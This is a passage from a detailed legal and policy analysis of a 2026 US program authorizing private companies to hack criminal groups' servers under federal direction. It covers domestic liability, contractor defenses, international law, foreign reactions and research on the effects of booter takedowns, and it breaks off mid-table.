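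The minimum bond of $1 million may be too small to influence a company with a valuable contract. Suppose a company with a $5 million contract could save $400,000 by skipping a required check of who else uses the servers it attacks, and thinks it has a 25% chance of getting caught. Its expected loss from the bond is 25% of $1 million, or $250,000, so it would gain $150,000 on average by breaking the contract. The departments could remove that gain by setting the bond above $1.6 million or by raising the chance of detection above 40%.

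The company might also lose the contract. If it still expected to make $2 million in profit from the work, its expected loss would rise to 25% of $3 million, or $750,000, and cheating would no longer make sense. For a company that wants to stay in the program, the threat of dismissal could matter more than the bond. The threat would be less convincing if the directors had few other companies to choose from.

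The bond could also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. A company that enters the wrong system must report itself to the NCC, which could cost it $1 million, and officials may have no other way of finding out. The contracts could avoid this problem by penalizing a promptly reported accident less than a breach the company concealed. Lee's bill would allow the government to take "part or all" of a bond, but the memorandum mentions only forfeiture, so the departments would have to write any smaller penalties into the contracts.

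## What would protect a company under American law?

A lawsuit or a criminal charge could cost a company far more than its bond. The August memorandum offers no immunity from either, although Crowell & Moring describes it as purporting to give immunity from federal prosecution. The closest provision is an instruction to the NCC to obey all applicable law, including the CFAA. Unless Congress passed a new law, a company would therefore have to rely on existing law and any protection it could negotiate in its contract.

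### The exemption in the CFAA

The program appears to depend on section 1030(f) of the CFAA. Under that section, the act "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a federal intelligence agency. Trump used almost the same words when he described the program as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations".

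The exemption arguably covers companies because it applies to an agency's activity and does not require the agency's own employees to carry it out. The FBI often works through informants and contractors, and it would be odd if a lawful FBI operation became a crime because a contractor typed the commands. Paul, Weiss thinks that approved operations may qualify and that the White House probably intended them to.

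But the section mentions only agencies. The federal wiretap law makes an exception for any "person acting under color of law", which can include a private helper, but Congress did not use that phrase here. Chertoff says no court has directly ruled on whether the exemption covers a private company working for the government. Courts have had little reason to, because law enforcement agencies have usually obtained a court's permission before disrupting criminals' computers, or have worked with foreign police acting in their own countries.

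The exemption also requires the activity to be "lawfully authorized". It does not itself give any agency the power to hack, so that power has to come from another law or a court order. Trump can tell the departments to use their existing powers, but he cannot amend a criminal statute by memorandum. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks which powers the departments will rely on, and whether those powers extend beyond a traditional criminal investigation. Copying a gang's files to identify its members looks like investigation, but wiping a server just to cost the gang money does not. The departments would probably have to call the wiping "protective", a term the act does not define.

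Federal prosecutors still seem unlikely to charge a company that follows its written instructions, because the Justice Department or Homeland Security would have told it to act. Courts also sometimes excuse people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was legal. But the usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so a later administration could prosecute a company until 2032 for an operation in 2027. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, Chertoff's firm, warned companies in March not to rely on informal promises that nobody would prosecute them.

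### Wiretap law

Surveillance operations raise a separate problem under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts intercepting messages and reading stored ones. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the August memorandum leaves this law unchanged. The law has no exemption as broad as section 1030(f). It protects people who rely in good faith on a court order or a statute, but a presidential memorandum is neither.

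Consent would protect a company in some cases. Someone acting for the government may intercept a conversation if one participant agrees, so an American could let a company monitor their own chat with an investment scammer. That person could not consent for the scammer's other victims, whose chats might be on the same server.

Courts have generally held that the wiretap rules do not apply to interceptions abroad, but some have treated an interception as also taking place where someone first listens to the communication. Under that approach, a company in Virginia that reads messages from a server in Asia could be intercepting them in Virginia. According to ComplexDiscovery, Mayer Brown's lawyers also asked whether the program's collection could count as "electronic surveillance" under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which often requires an order from a special court.

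A company that expects to collect Americans' messages should want a court order, even if the directors think it unnecessary, because the directors' signatures would protect it much less.

### Lawsuits by third parties

An innocent business whose computers were damaged in an operation would have trouble suing the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits over wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes claims that arise in foreign countries and does not cover contractors. The participating company may be the only defendant the business can realistically sue.

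A victim might sue the company under the CFAA itself, but ComplexDiscovery explains that the act limits such suits. The victim usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, unless the operation caused certain other harms, such as an injury or interference with medical care. A shop that lost $3,000 in sales probably could not sue. A travel agency that lost $300,000 would have two years to file and could generally recover only its economic losses. If section 1030(f) covers the operation, the claim fails because the act did not prohibit what the company did.

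That would not stop claims under state law. Olsen and colleagues list negligence, trespass, property damage and breach of contract among the possibilities. Two older Supreme Court cases give contractors a partial defense against such claims.

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor building dikes for the government on the Missouri River washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court ruled for the contractor, holding that a contractor is not liable for work the government validly authorized if it stays within that authority.

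*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court decided that the manufacturer could not be held liable under state law for a design the government had chosen. This defense applies only if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of to the government.

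### What the Supreme Court decided in Hencely

The Supreme Court explained the limits of these defenses in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a former soldier, had sued Fluor, a military contractor, over a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for one of Fluor's subcontractors. An Army investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required, and that he had built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job.

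A lower court had dismissed the suit, reasoning that state law could not apply to contractors in combat operations under military command, even if they had disobeyed instructions. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision blocked the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct at issue.

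The Court ruled on preemption, which is whether federal law displaces state law, although Chertoff describes the ruling as a limit on contractors' "sovereign immunity". A participating company would therefore have to show that state law punished it for something the government had told it to do. Showing that it worked for a government that people cannot easily sue would not be enough.

A company's protection would depend on how much detail the directors put in their approval. Thomas repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not specify how to build it. The manufacturer must still include any safety feature that state law requires, because it can obey both the contract and the law. An approval to "take the leak site offline" is much like that order, since it specifies a result but not a method. If the company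 chose a method that also crashed a school's website, officials would not have ordered that harm.

Olsen and colleagues therefore advise contractors to get explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation. The advice is sound, but hard to follow inside an unfamiliar system. Detailed instructions would also be easier to break by accident. A broad approval would give the company more room to adapt, but a weaker defense for each decision it made on its own.

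Following orders exactly might not protect a company either. Thomas recounted the case of Captain Little, a naval officer who seized a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France. Little was following orders from the secretary of the navy, but in 1804 the Court found that the orders exceeded what Congress had allowed and held him personally liable. A participating company could similarly be held liable if a court decides that the president or the directors had no power to authorize its operation.

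The dissenting justices worried that trials would expose sensitive military documents and decisions. A company sued over the program might need such documents to defend itself. Its best evidence could be an operations package containing classified material, which the government could withhold under the state secrets privilege. The privilege covers evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. It would sometimes end the lawsuit, but it could also leave the company without proof that it had followed instructions. Wiley Rein's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* advises companies to find out in advance whether the government would invoke the privilege to protect them.

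*Hencely* could also make the program more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to reconsider how they price contracts.

### State prosecutors and In re Neagle

States have their own anti-hacking laws, and section 1030(f) provides no exemption from them. A state might claim jurisdiction because the company's staff worked there, even if the server was abroad. A presidential pardon would not help, since it covers only federal crimes.

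The company's main defense would come from *In re Neagle*, an 1890 Supreme Court case. David Neagle, a deputy US marshal, was guarding Justice Stephen Field when he shot and killed a man who had attacked the justice in a California railway station. California held Neagle for murder. The Supreme Court freed him because he was doing his federal duty and did no more than was necessary and proper.

Chertoff says it is unclear whether this immunity extends to private actors. Neagle was a federal officer, and the immunity exists to keep states from obstructing the federal government's work. In *Hencely*, Thomas quoted an earlier decision that contractors "do not perform governmental functions" and are not government agencies. That passage concerned state regulation and taxes, so it does not settle the matter for criminal charges. A company could argue that jailing a contractor's employees would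 obstruct a federal operation as much as jailing an FBI agent would. This argument is reasonable, but the first employee to rely on it would be taking a risk.

Even a company that could use *Neagle* would have to show that federal law authorized its conduct. Federal law allows people "acting under" a federal officer to move many state cases to federal court, but moving a case does not establish the *Neagle* defense.

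In practice, few state prosecutors would charge a company for disabling a foreign scam website. They would be more likely to charge one that botched an operation and shut down a hospital in their own state.

### A botched operation

If an American business owned the travel agency whose website shares a server with the hypothetical leak site, the agency's legal position would depend less on how much it lost than on how the company came to cause the loss.

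| What happens | CFAA exemption | Defense against a state-law suit |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows detailed instructions, which accept that the agency will be offline for an hour | Plausible but untested | Fairly strong, if the approval was lawful |
| The instructions leave the method open, and the company picks one that destroys the agency's bookings | Plausible but untested | Weak, because officials did not order the harmful choice |
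| The company wipes the whole server, although the approval covered only the leak site | Probably lost for everything outside the approval | Almost none |
| The company follows its instructions, but the directors failed to get a warrant they needed | Doubtful | Weak, because the authority may have been invalid |

In the third case, the employee might have typed one wrong command. That would probably rule out the most serious CFAA damage charge, which requires intent to cause harm. But the act also covers people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization and damage it by accident. The company knew it lacked the owner's permission, so it would need the exemption, yet its mistake had taken it outside what the directors approved.

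The company would then have to stop and report the error to the NCC. Stopping might limit the damage, but it would not make the deletion lawful, and the agency's lawyers would want the report. The company could also lose its bond. The August memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so the company could not insist on federal protection under it and would need a promise of protection in its contract.

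### Would the Fourth Amendment bind the companies?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government and its agents, but not by private parties acting on their own. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court judged whether a private party was acting as an agent by considering whether the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in the search. A company in the program would search a system under written federal direction, so it would almost certainly qualify as an agent.

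A company that claims the CFAA's exemption for government activity would find it hard to avoid the constitutional limits on government searches, because any federal control that makes its hacking a government activity would also make its search a government search.

Most operations might not need a warrant. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. It probably would not protect a foreign gang member's server abroad either. That ruling does not cover searches of an American's data, and searching a server inside the United States would ordinarily require a warrant. Michael Garcia, a former federal cybersecurity official, is among those who worry about the lack of court oversight, according to ComplexDiscovery.

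If a company searched an American's computer illegally, a court might exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. To get compensation, the victim would probably have to rely on a statute or state law, because in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to let people sue private federal contractors for damages directly under the Constitution.

Companies would need better records than most keep. ComplexDiscovery expects defendants to ask which director approved an operation, when, and against what targets. Commercial security software records what happened on a network, but usually not who had permission to do it.

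### Work that only officials may do

The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions could limit what the companies do. Federal contracting rules have long listed "the direct conduct of criminal investigations" as work for government employees. Calling an operation an investigation therefore helps it fit the CFAA exemption but also makes it look more like work that a contractor may not do.

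The departments could answer that officials would direct the investigation and the company would only carry out technical steps. The memorandum supports this answer because it leaves approval to the executive directors. The answer is less convincing the more decisions the company makes during an operation, such as which account to enter next or which files to delete. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law therefore asks how much discretion the companies would have.

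A federal supervisor who watched the operation and made those decisions would help with both this rule and the contractor defenses. The departments would have to hire enough supervisors who understood the work, but the government hopes to get skilled hackers from the companies.

### Indemnification

Since no defense covers every mistake, companies will probably ask for indemnification, a promise that the government will pay their losses. The Antideficiency Act is again an obstacle because, as Olsen and colleagues explain, it generally bars such open-ended promises.

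The departments could promise a company a fixed amount and set the money aside. If they reserved $10 million and the company's operation caused $200 million in losses at a cloud provider and its customers, the company could still owe $190 million. Some federal contracts also reimburse a company for claims that its insurance does not cover, but only if money is available when the claim arises.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows the government to promise much more. It lets the president authorize agencies to make contracts outside the usual rules when that would help the national defense, and agencies have used it to indemnify contractors without a fixed limit. The executive order that carries out the law lists Homeland Security among the agencies that may use it but does not appear to list the Justice Department. The president could probably add Justice by another order, since the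 FBI does national security work. Until then, a company worried about large claims would have a good reason to sign with Homeland Security instead of Justice.

Officials would still have to decide that fighting criminal gangs helps the national defense and that the risk is "unusually hazardous". The federal contracting rules do not define that phrase, and agencies have mostly applied it to things like nuclear work and weapons. A small operation against a phishing website would have trouble meeting that standard. One that might disrupt a large cloud service could meet it more easily, but the directors might hesitate to approve it.

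This kind of indemnification could cover honest mistakes that the contractor defenses do not, but it would not protect anyone from prison. The standard clause excludes losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of a company's senior managers, but it does not exclude every error by an employee.

Wiley Rein's alert suggests that companies should also negotiate who would pay their lawyers, what counts as the "non-compliance" that forfeits a bond, and what happens if they refuse to carry out an approved operation. The last point matters because a company with doubts about a target should not have to choose between losing its contract and risking a lawsuit.

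### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is a less promising option. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from selling anti-terrorism products and services. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product or service under the act, the seller's liability is limited for claims arising from an act of terrorism.

The act applies only to terrorist attacks, but most lawsuits over the program would arise from the company's own operation. If a company wiped a travel agency's records while pursuing an investment scam, no terrorist attack would have occurred. The attack must also cause harm in the United States, or to certain American aircraft and ships. The act might help a company sued for failing to stop a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, but Congress would have to amend it to make it useful for ordinary operations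 against criminals.

### What Congress could change

CSIS wants Congress to give companies in the program blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. This would make joining much more attractive, but if the protection covered companies that ignored their instructions, companies would have less reason to obey, and innocent people might have no way to recover their losses. Congress would also have to make clear that operations from that year would stay protected, because many lawsuits would come later.

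A narrower law could extend section 1030(f) to contractors acting within a written approval and override state law to the same extent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes a similar choice for military contractors after *Hencely*. Congress could block lawsuits against these contractors in general, or only when they followed specific government commands.

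The law on atomic weapons testing offers a fairer model, and Thomas cited it as proof that Congress knows how to protect contractors. It redirects claims against testing contractors to the government. A similar law for the program would let the travel agency sue the government. Congress would also have to lift the Tort Claims Act's exclusion of foreign claims, or the agency might still get nothing for damage to a server abroad.

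In 2008, Congress gave retroactive immunity to telephone companies that faced dozens of lawsuits for helping with President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance. That immunity depended partly on written assurances that the president had authorized the surveillance and that officials had found it lawful. A company participating in the cyber program would be wise to keep similar documents, but it could not count on Congress to grant immunity again.

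### The law on sharing threat information

Businesses that only supply information may be protected by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats. As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) for ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, before Congress extended it through September. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

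Most of the disagreement over renewing the information-sharing law is about the federal cybersecurity agency. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, accuses the agency of threatening free speech and wants any long-term renewal to include limits on it. Trump's cyber officials support a renewal without new conditions. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version of that bill contains one, but the Senate version does not.

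The Congressional Research Service report *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that private information sharing may collapse without the law's explicit permission. The law has lapsed twice, too briefly to test that prediction well, but the lapses have made planning harder. A bank's lawyers could reasonably delay an agreement with a participating company until they know whether the protection will last.

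Renewing the law would help the program only partly. The law covers information about threats to computer systems and data, so the address of a ransomware server would probably qualify. An investment scam victim's bank records might not, because the scammer may have persuaded the victim to send money without hacking anything.

The law also distinguishes between federal and non-federal recipients, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks which a participating company would be. The law does not authorize the hacking itself. It allows companies to take "defensive measures", but Olsen and colleagues note that the definition excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms someone else's system or gives unauthorized access to it. The bank might be protected for passing on a server's address, but the company that acted on the tip would still need section 1030(f).

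## What happens when an operation crosses into another country?

Nearly every operation would reach a computer outside the United States. Section 1030(f), the contractor defenses and any federal indemnity are protections under US law, and they would not bind a judge in London or Berlin.

That computer would often be outside the gang's own country too. A ransomware gang in Russia might rent a server in Germany and hide its traffic behind hijacked home routers in Brazil. Criminals mostly use the same big hosting companies as everyone else, including OVH in France and Hetzner in Germany, according to *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, a critical essay by a security specialist who tested the defenses of NATO governments and their allies for about eleven years. Much of their other equipment is stolen, such as a small firm's website that they have secretly taken over. Steptoe notes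 that both of the American takedowns it treats as precedents for the program disabled networks running on devices whose owners may have been innocent.

A country can become involved even if an operation only passes through it. In August 2025, a Chinese industry association accused the United States of attacking China via Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands. China's Foreign Ministry endorsed the accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025).

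The public text of the August memorandum does not require anyone to tell foreign computer owners what happened, repair their machines or pay for the damage. The White House gave three examples of mistakes that require a company to stop, and all three involve Americans or computers in the United States. These are only examples, so the directors could add mistakes that affect foreign bystanders.

### The company in a foreign court

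Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly without authorization, with a maximum sentence of two years. Impairing a computer without authorization carries up to ten years, and recklessness is enough, so an operator who took an obvious risk of crashing a server could be guilty without meaning to crash it. The act applies if the target computer is in Britain, wherever the hacker is. European Union Directive 2013/40 requires similar laws in nearly all member states. According to *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, none of these laws makes an exception for hacking that American law enforcement has authorized.

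The owner's consent would usually solve the problem by making the access authorized. A company could ask the small firm with the hijacked website for permission. Consent is harder to get for a server the gang has rented, because the gang, as the customer, may be the one entitled to control access to it.

Prosecutors in an allied country would probably not want to charge someone for disabling a scam website at Washington's request, but they might if the operation had shut down a local hospital. Unfriendly countries have less reason to hold back. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and used them to download evidence from computers in Russia. Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents in 2002. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that Russia, China,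 Iran and North Korea could prosecute or sanction participating companies and their employees.

The United States would be unlikely to extradite an engineer for work it had ordered, but the engineer could be arrested while traveling. Under the European arrest warrant, for example, Spain could arrest an engineer on holiday there and send them to Germany for trial. For computer crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, Spain would not check whether the conduct was a crime under Spanish law.

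An American has been detained abroad over a US government operation, though one much more serious than hacking foreign criminals. The CIA abducted a cleric in Milan in 2003, and Italian courts convicted more than twenty Americans in their absence. Portugal detained one of them, Sabrina de Sousa, at Lisbon airport in 2015, and she came close to being extradited before Italy's president partly pardoned her in 2017.

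Uren thinks good operational security can deal with the risk to staff by hiding their identities from foreign governments. That would help, but criminal trials and leaks can expose names years later. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* predicts that companies will keep lists of countries their operators should avoid.

A company with offices abroad faces greater risks. The EU directive lets member states temporarily or permanently ban a company from doing business or close the establishments it used for the crime. A government could also charge local employees who knew nothing about the operation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how the program would protect companies from such consequences, and the administration has not publicly answered.

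### Lawsuits after the Bahrain ruling

Foreign victims may also be able to sue. In the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain alleged that Bahrain's agents had infected their computers with spyware, and that discovering this caused them psychiatric harm. Bahrain claimed state immunity, which normally prevents one country's courts from hearing claims against another. British law makes an exception for injury or property damage "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom", but the agents were probably abroad.

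The court ruled against Bahrain on 27 July by three votes to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain from abroad is an act in Britain, much as setting off an explosion there with a remote-controlled drone would be. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, argued that the agents acted where they typed their commands and that only the effects were in Britain. He found no example of a country denying immunity when the foreign agent was outside its territory. The judges assumed the allegations were true in order to decide the legal question, so the dissidents still have to prove them.

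WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign of the legal risk in cross-border hacking. Under the ruling, someone in Britain injured by one of the program's operations could perhaps sue the US government there, although American law would block the same claim in US courts. The exception covers death, personal injury and damage to physical property, so a shop that lost only data or sales would probably have no claim against the government.

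The shop might sue the company instead. The company would presumably reply that it shared the US government's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, made a similar argument when WhatsApp sued it in the United States, claiming immunity because it had acted for foreign governments. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected that argument and let the lawsuit proceed. A British judge would not have to follow that decision, but the shop's lawyers would cite it.

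### When a contractor's act counts as the government's

The main rules on governments' responsibility to each other come from the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

Under article 8, a private person's conduct counts as a state's act if the person is "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Article 5 covers people and companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a prison.

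Article 8 fits the program almost perfectly, because companies may act only under federal direction and control. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* argues that this control answers the charge of vigilantism but also makes the operations acts of the United States. That seems right for any operation the directors approve, and the US government could not plausibly blame such an operation on a rogue company.

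Responsibility is less clear if a company ignores its instructions. Under articles 5 and 7 together, the state remains responsible even when the company exceeds its authority, as long as the company was acting in its official role. If only article 8 applied, the United States could argue that a company was no longer acting for the government when it wiped a server it had been told to leave alone.

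A state that breaks international law must stop and make full reparation. The state's responsibility does not necessarily protect the people who carried out the operation from prosecution. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985, France admitted responsibility and later paid compensation, but New Zealand still convicted and imprisoned two of the agents.

Calling an operation an act of the United States could even hurt an innocent victim. Many cyber insurance policies sold through the Lloyd's market in London exclude state-backed attacks. Under the standard clauses, the first consideration is whether the government of the country where the damaged system is located has blamed a state. If the Dutch government blamed the United States for damage to a dental practice's server, the practice's insurer would have a stronger argument for refusing to pay, though the result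 would depend on the policy's wording.

### Does an intrusion violate sovereignty if it breaks nothing?

An operation can be an act of the United States without being illegal. An effects operation that destroys equipment in another country without its consent is hard to defend as legal. Governments disagree about whether a surveillance operation that copies files and leaves the server running is legal.

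France said in 2019 that any unauthorized entry into French systems by another state may violate its sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, calling any such access unlawful. Their case rests on an analogy with physical spying. An agent who secretly crosses a border to copy documents violates the country's sovereignty even if nothing is missing afterward, so copying them over a network should not be legal either. A rule that depended on damage would also give little protection to countries that cannot detect skilled intruders.

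The United States rejects the view that international law prohibits every cyber operation without the host country's consent. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said there was not enough consistent state practice to establish such a rule. Governments constantly spy on one another's computers, and few treat each discovery as a breach of law. A strict rule might also protect a gang's server in a country whose government did not know it was there. Germany takes a middle position, holding that effects below a certain threshold are not a violation.

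Britain has sided with the United States since 2018, when its attorney general said he saw no rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. But in the Bahrain case the majority called remote surveillance a serious interference with British territorial sovereignty. The ruling makes Britain's position awkward, though it did not settle the international question because the judges were interpreting a British statute.

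Trump's description of the program as law enforcement creates another problem. Even countries that tolerate foreign spying generally expect foreign police to ask permission before working on their territory. An international court ruled in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

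Countries are less strict in practice. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to hack more than 8,000 computers in about 120 countries while investigating a child abuse website, and police in many of those countries used the resulting leads. That suggests allies will accept some uninvited American hacking, at least by the FBI and against a crime that nearly everyone wants to stop.

The United States could try to justify an operation as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state takes in response to another state's violation. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* notes that this doctrine applies most clearly to wrongs by states, while the program targets non-state groups. The host country may have done nothing wrong, so its consent is a much safer justification.

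The memorandum requires the program to comply with US international obligations, and the Justice Department's review covers them too. Government lawyers who follow the American view would probably decide that a surveillance operation does not need the host country's permission. The memorandum still allows the directors to ask for permission when the server is in a friendly country, which would avoid most of these disputes.

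### The slower route through foreign police

The established way to get evidence from another country is mutual legal assistance. An American prosecutor drafts a request, the Justice Department sends it to its counterpart abroad, and local officials decide whether it complies with their law. They may need a court order before the police can collect the data. In 2014 a committee of countries that are parties to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that replies normally took six to 24 months.

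The Budapest Convention speeds up parts of cross-border investigations. About eighty countries have joined, including the United States and most of Europe, but not Russia or China. Each must keep a contact point available 24 hours a day, and a country can ask another to preserve data while the formal request goes through. Article 32 allows investigators to obtain data stored in another member country directly if someone with the legal authority to disclose it agrees, but it does not permit them to break into computers there.

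Joint operations can be faster, and companies can take part. In March 2019 the Czech security firm Avast told France's Gendarmerie that it had found a way to neutralize Retadup, malware whose control servers were mostly in France. French police got a prosecutor's approval and in July, a little over three months after the process began, replaced the criminals' server with one that made infected computers delete the malware. Most of those computers were in Latin America, and there is no public sign that France asked the countries involved first, so France may be less strict about sovereignty in practice than in its stated views.

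Informal requests are the fastest way to get criminals' servers abroad taken down. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* says hosting companies often remove them within hours because they trust the researcher who asks. It predicts that these companies and foreign response teams will share less if an American firm might use their information to propose an attack. This is plausible, but there is no evidence of it yet.

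The case for the program is strongest where foreign governments won't cooperate. The same essay opposes the program but concedes that some governments leave legal requests unanswered for years and others warn the target. But a gang protected by such a government may rent its servers in Germany, where the police would help. The directors could require a company to explain in its operations package why the host country's police could not act in time.

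### How other governments have responded

As of early December 2026, no allied government appears to have publicly supported or condemned the program. In *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, Roussey (2026) argues that private hack-backs are unacceptable to France and that the world should not allow them. This is a commentator's view, but it is close to an official French position. In 2018 France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, whose supporters promise to prevent companies from hacking back for their own purposes or those of other private parties. The United States joined in 2021. It could argue that participating companies act for the government, but this argument would be weaker if victims paid for the operations.

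Other Europeans may be more sympathetic. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) argues that governments need to work with companies against AI-powered threats and that the United States is starting to define how to do so.

On 11 November, fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed voluntary guidelines for commercial hacking firms. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that the guidelines call on firms to vet customers, stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk, and consider remedies for victims of human rights abuses. The French foreign ministry said the guidelines do not call into question uses that states consider legitimate, including fighting organized crime. The United States could therefore endorse them without changing its program.

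Russia's government does not appear to have responded either. The state news agency RIA Novosti covered the memorandum the day after Trump signed it, in *Трамп наделил правоохранительные органы полномочиями по кибератакам* ("Trump gives law enforcement agencies powers to conduct cyberattacks", 2026).

China's clearest response came through state media. Global Times' *US cyberattack push risks fueling 'privateer-style' cyber piracy, disrupts global cyberspace order* (2026) quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who said the United States was bringing previously covert practices into the open and predicted that its contractors would pose as non-state actors. According to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire" two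 weeks later, but he was responding to American seizures of web domains.

Uren doubts that any government will complain when the hacking of criminals in its country disrupts its own activities. A government that secretly uses a gang may well prefer to stay quiet. An ally whose hospital or bank had lost its data would not have that reason to stay quiet, so the current lack of complaints is weak evidence of what would happen after a serious mistake.

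### What other countries let companies do

A 2025 Japanese law allows the country's police and armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks. Companies that run critical infrastructure report incidents and supply information, but officials do the hacking. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, and officials must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad. The August memorandum does not require independent approval or the secretary of state's personal involvement, although the State Department takes part in deconfliction.

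France gives companies a larger technical role. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia took over an internet address used to control computers infected with PlugX, a spying program. It developed a way to remove PlugX remotely and offered it to the affected countries, so each could decide whether to use it on its own territory. French authorities began their cleanup in July 2024. The FBI obtained American warrants and finished its part in January 2025, about sixteen months after Sekoia acquired the address. This process respected each country's authority, but it would be too slow against a gang that changes servers every week.

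China goes much further than either. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of the contractor i-Soon. They alleged that the company hacked for China's security ministries, and that it also hacked on its own initiative and then sold the ministries what it found. They said it billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. China denies such accusations.

The American program differs from the alleged Chinese arrangement because a company would need approval before each break-in and could target only criminal groups. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* accepts that this legal distinction survives but argues that American officials will have more trouble explaining it when they next denounce Chinese contractors. Its author used to cite Washington's opposition to private proxies when discouraging other governments from building similar programs,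 and says that argument is no longer available.

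## Does disrupting cybercriminals reduce crime?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported an operation under the program, so the best evidence on whether it would reduce crime comes from earlier disruptions by police, the military and technology companies. Most relied on court orders and seizures rather than private hacking, but they tested the same premise, that criminals who lose their servers will do less harm.

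### Attacks for hire

Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns most carefully in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month. Police believe many customers are minors, and a typical customer wants to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

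This market is unusually easy to study because most booters advertise a running count of their attacks. Researchers can also set up honeypots, decoys that mimic the badly configured computers booters use to amplify their traffic, and record every attack that tries to use them. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used both kinds of data to look for periods when weekly attacks fell well below the number expected from the trend and the time of year.

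The biggest operation they studied took place in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators. Recorded attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied the same takedown with different data and found a smaller drop. It also found that within three days, one seized booter was attracting substantial traffic at a new address, which its owner had registered six months earlier.

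Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022. The FBI seized 49 domains, which took half of the working booters offline, and in May 2023 it seized 13 more. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets to compare attacks before and after the seizures. The first wave reduced attacks by 20–40%, but they recovered within about six weeks. The second had no clear effect. Some of the researchers had helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, which might have inclined them to find success, so their finding of little lasting effect is more credible.

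| Action against booters | Change in recorded attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
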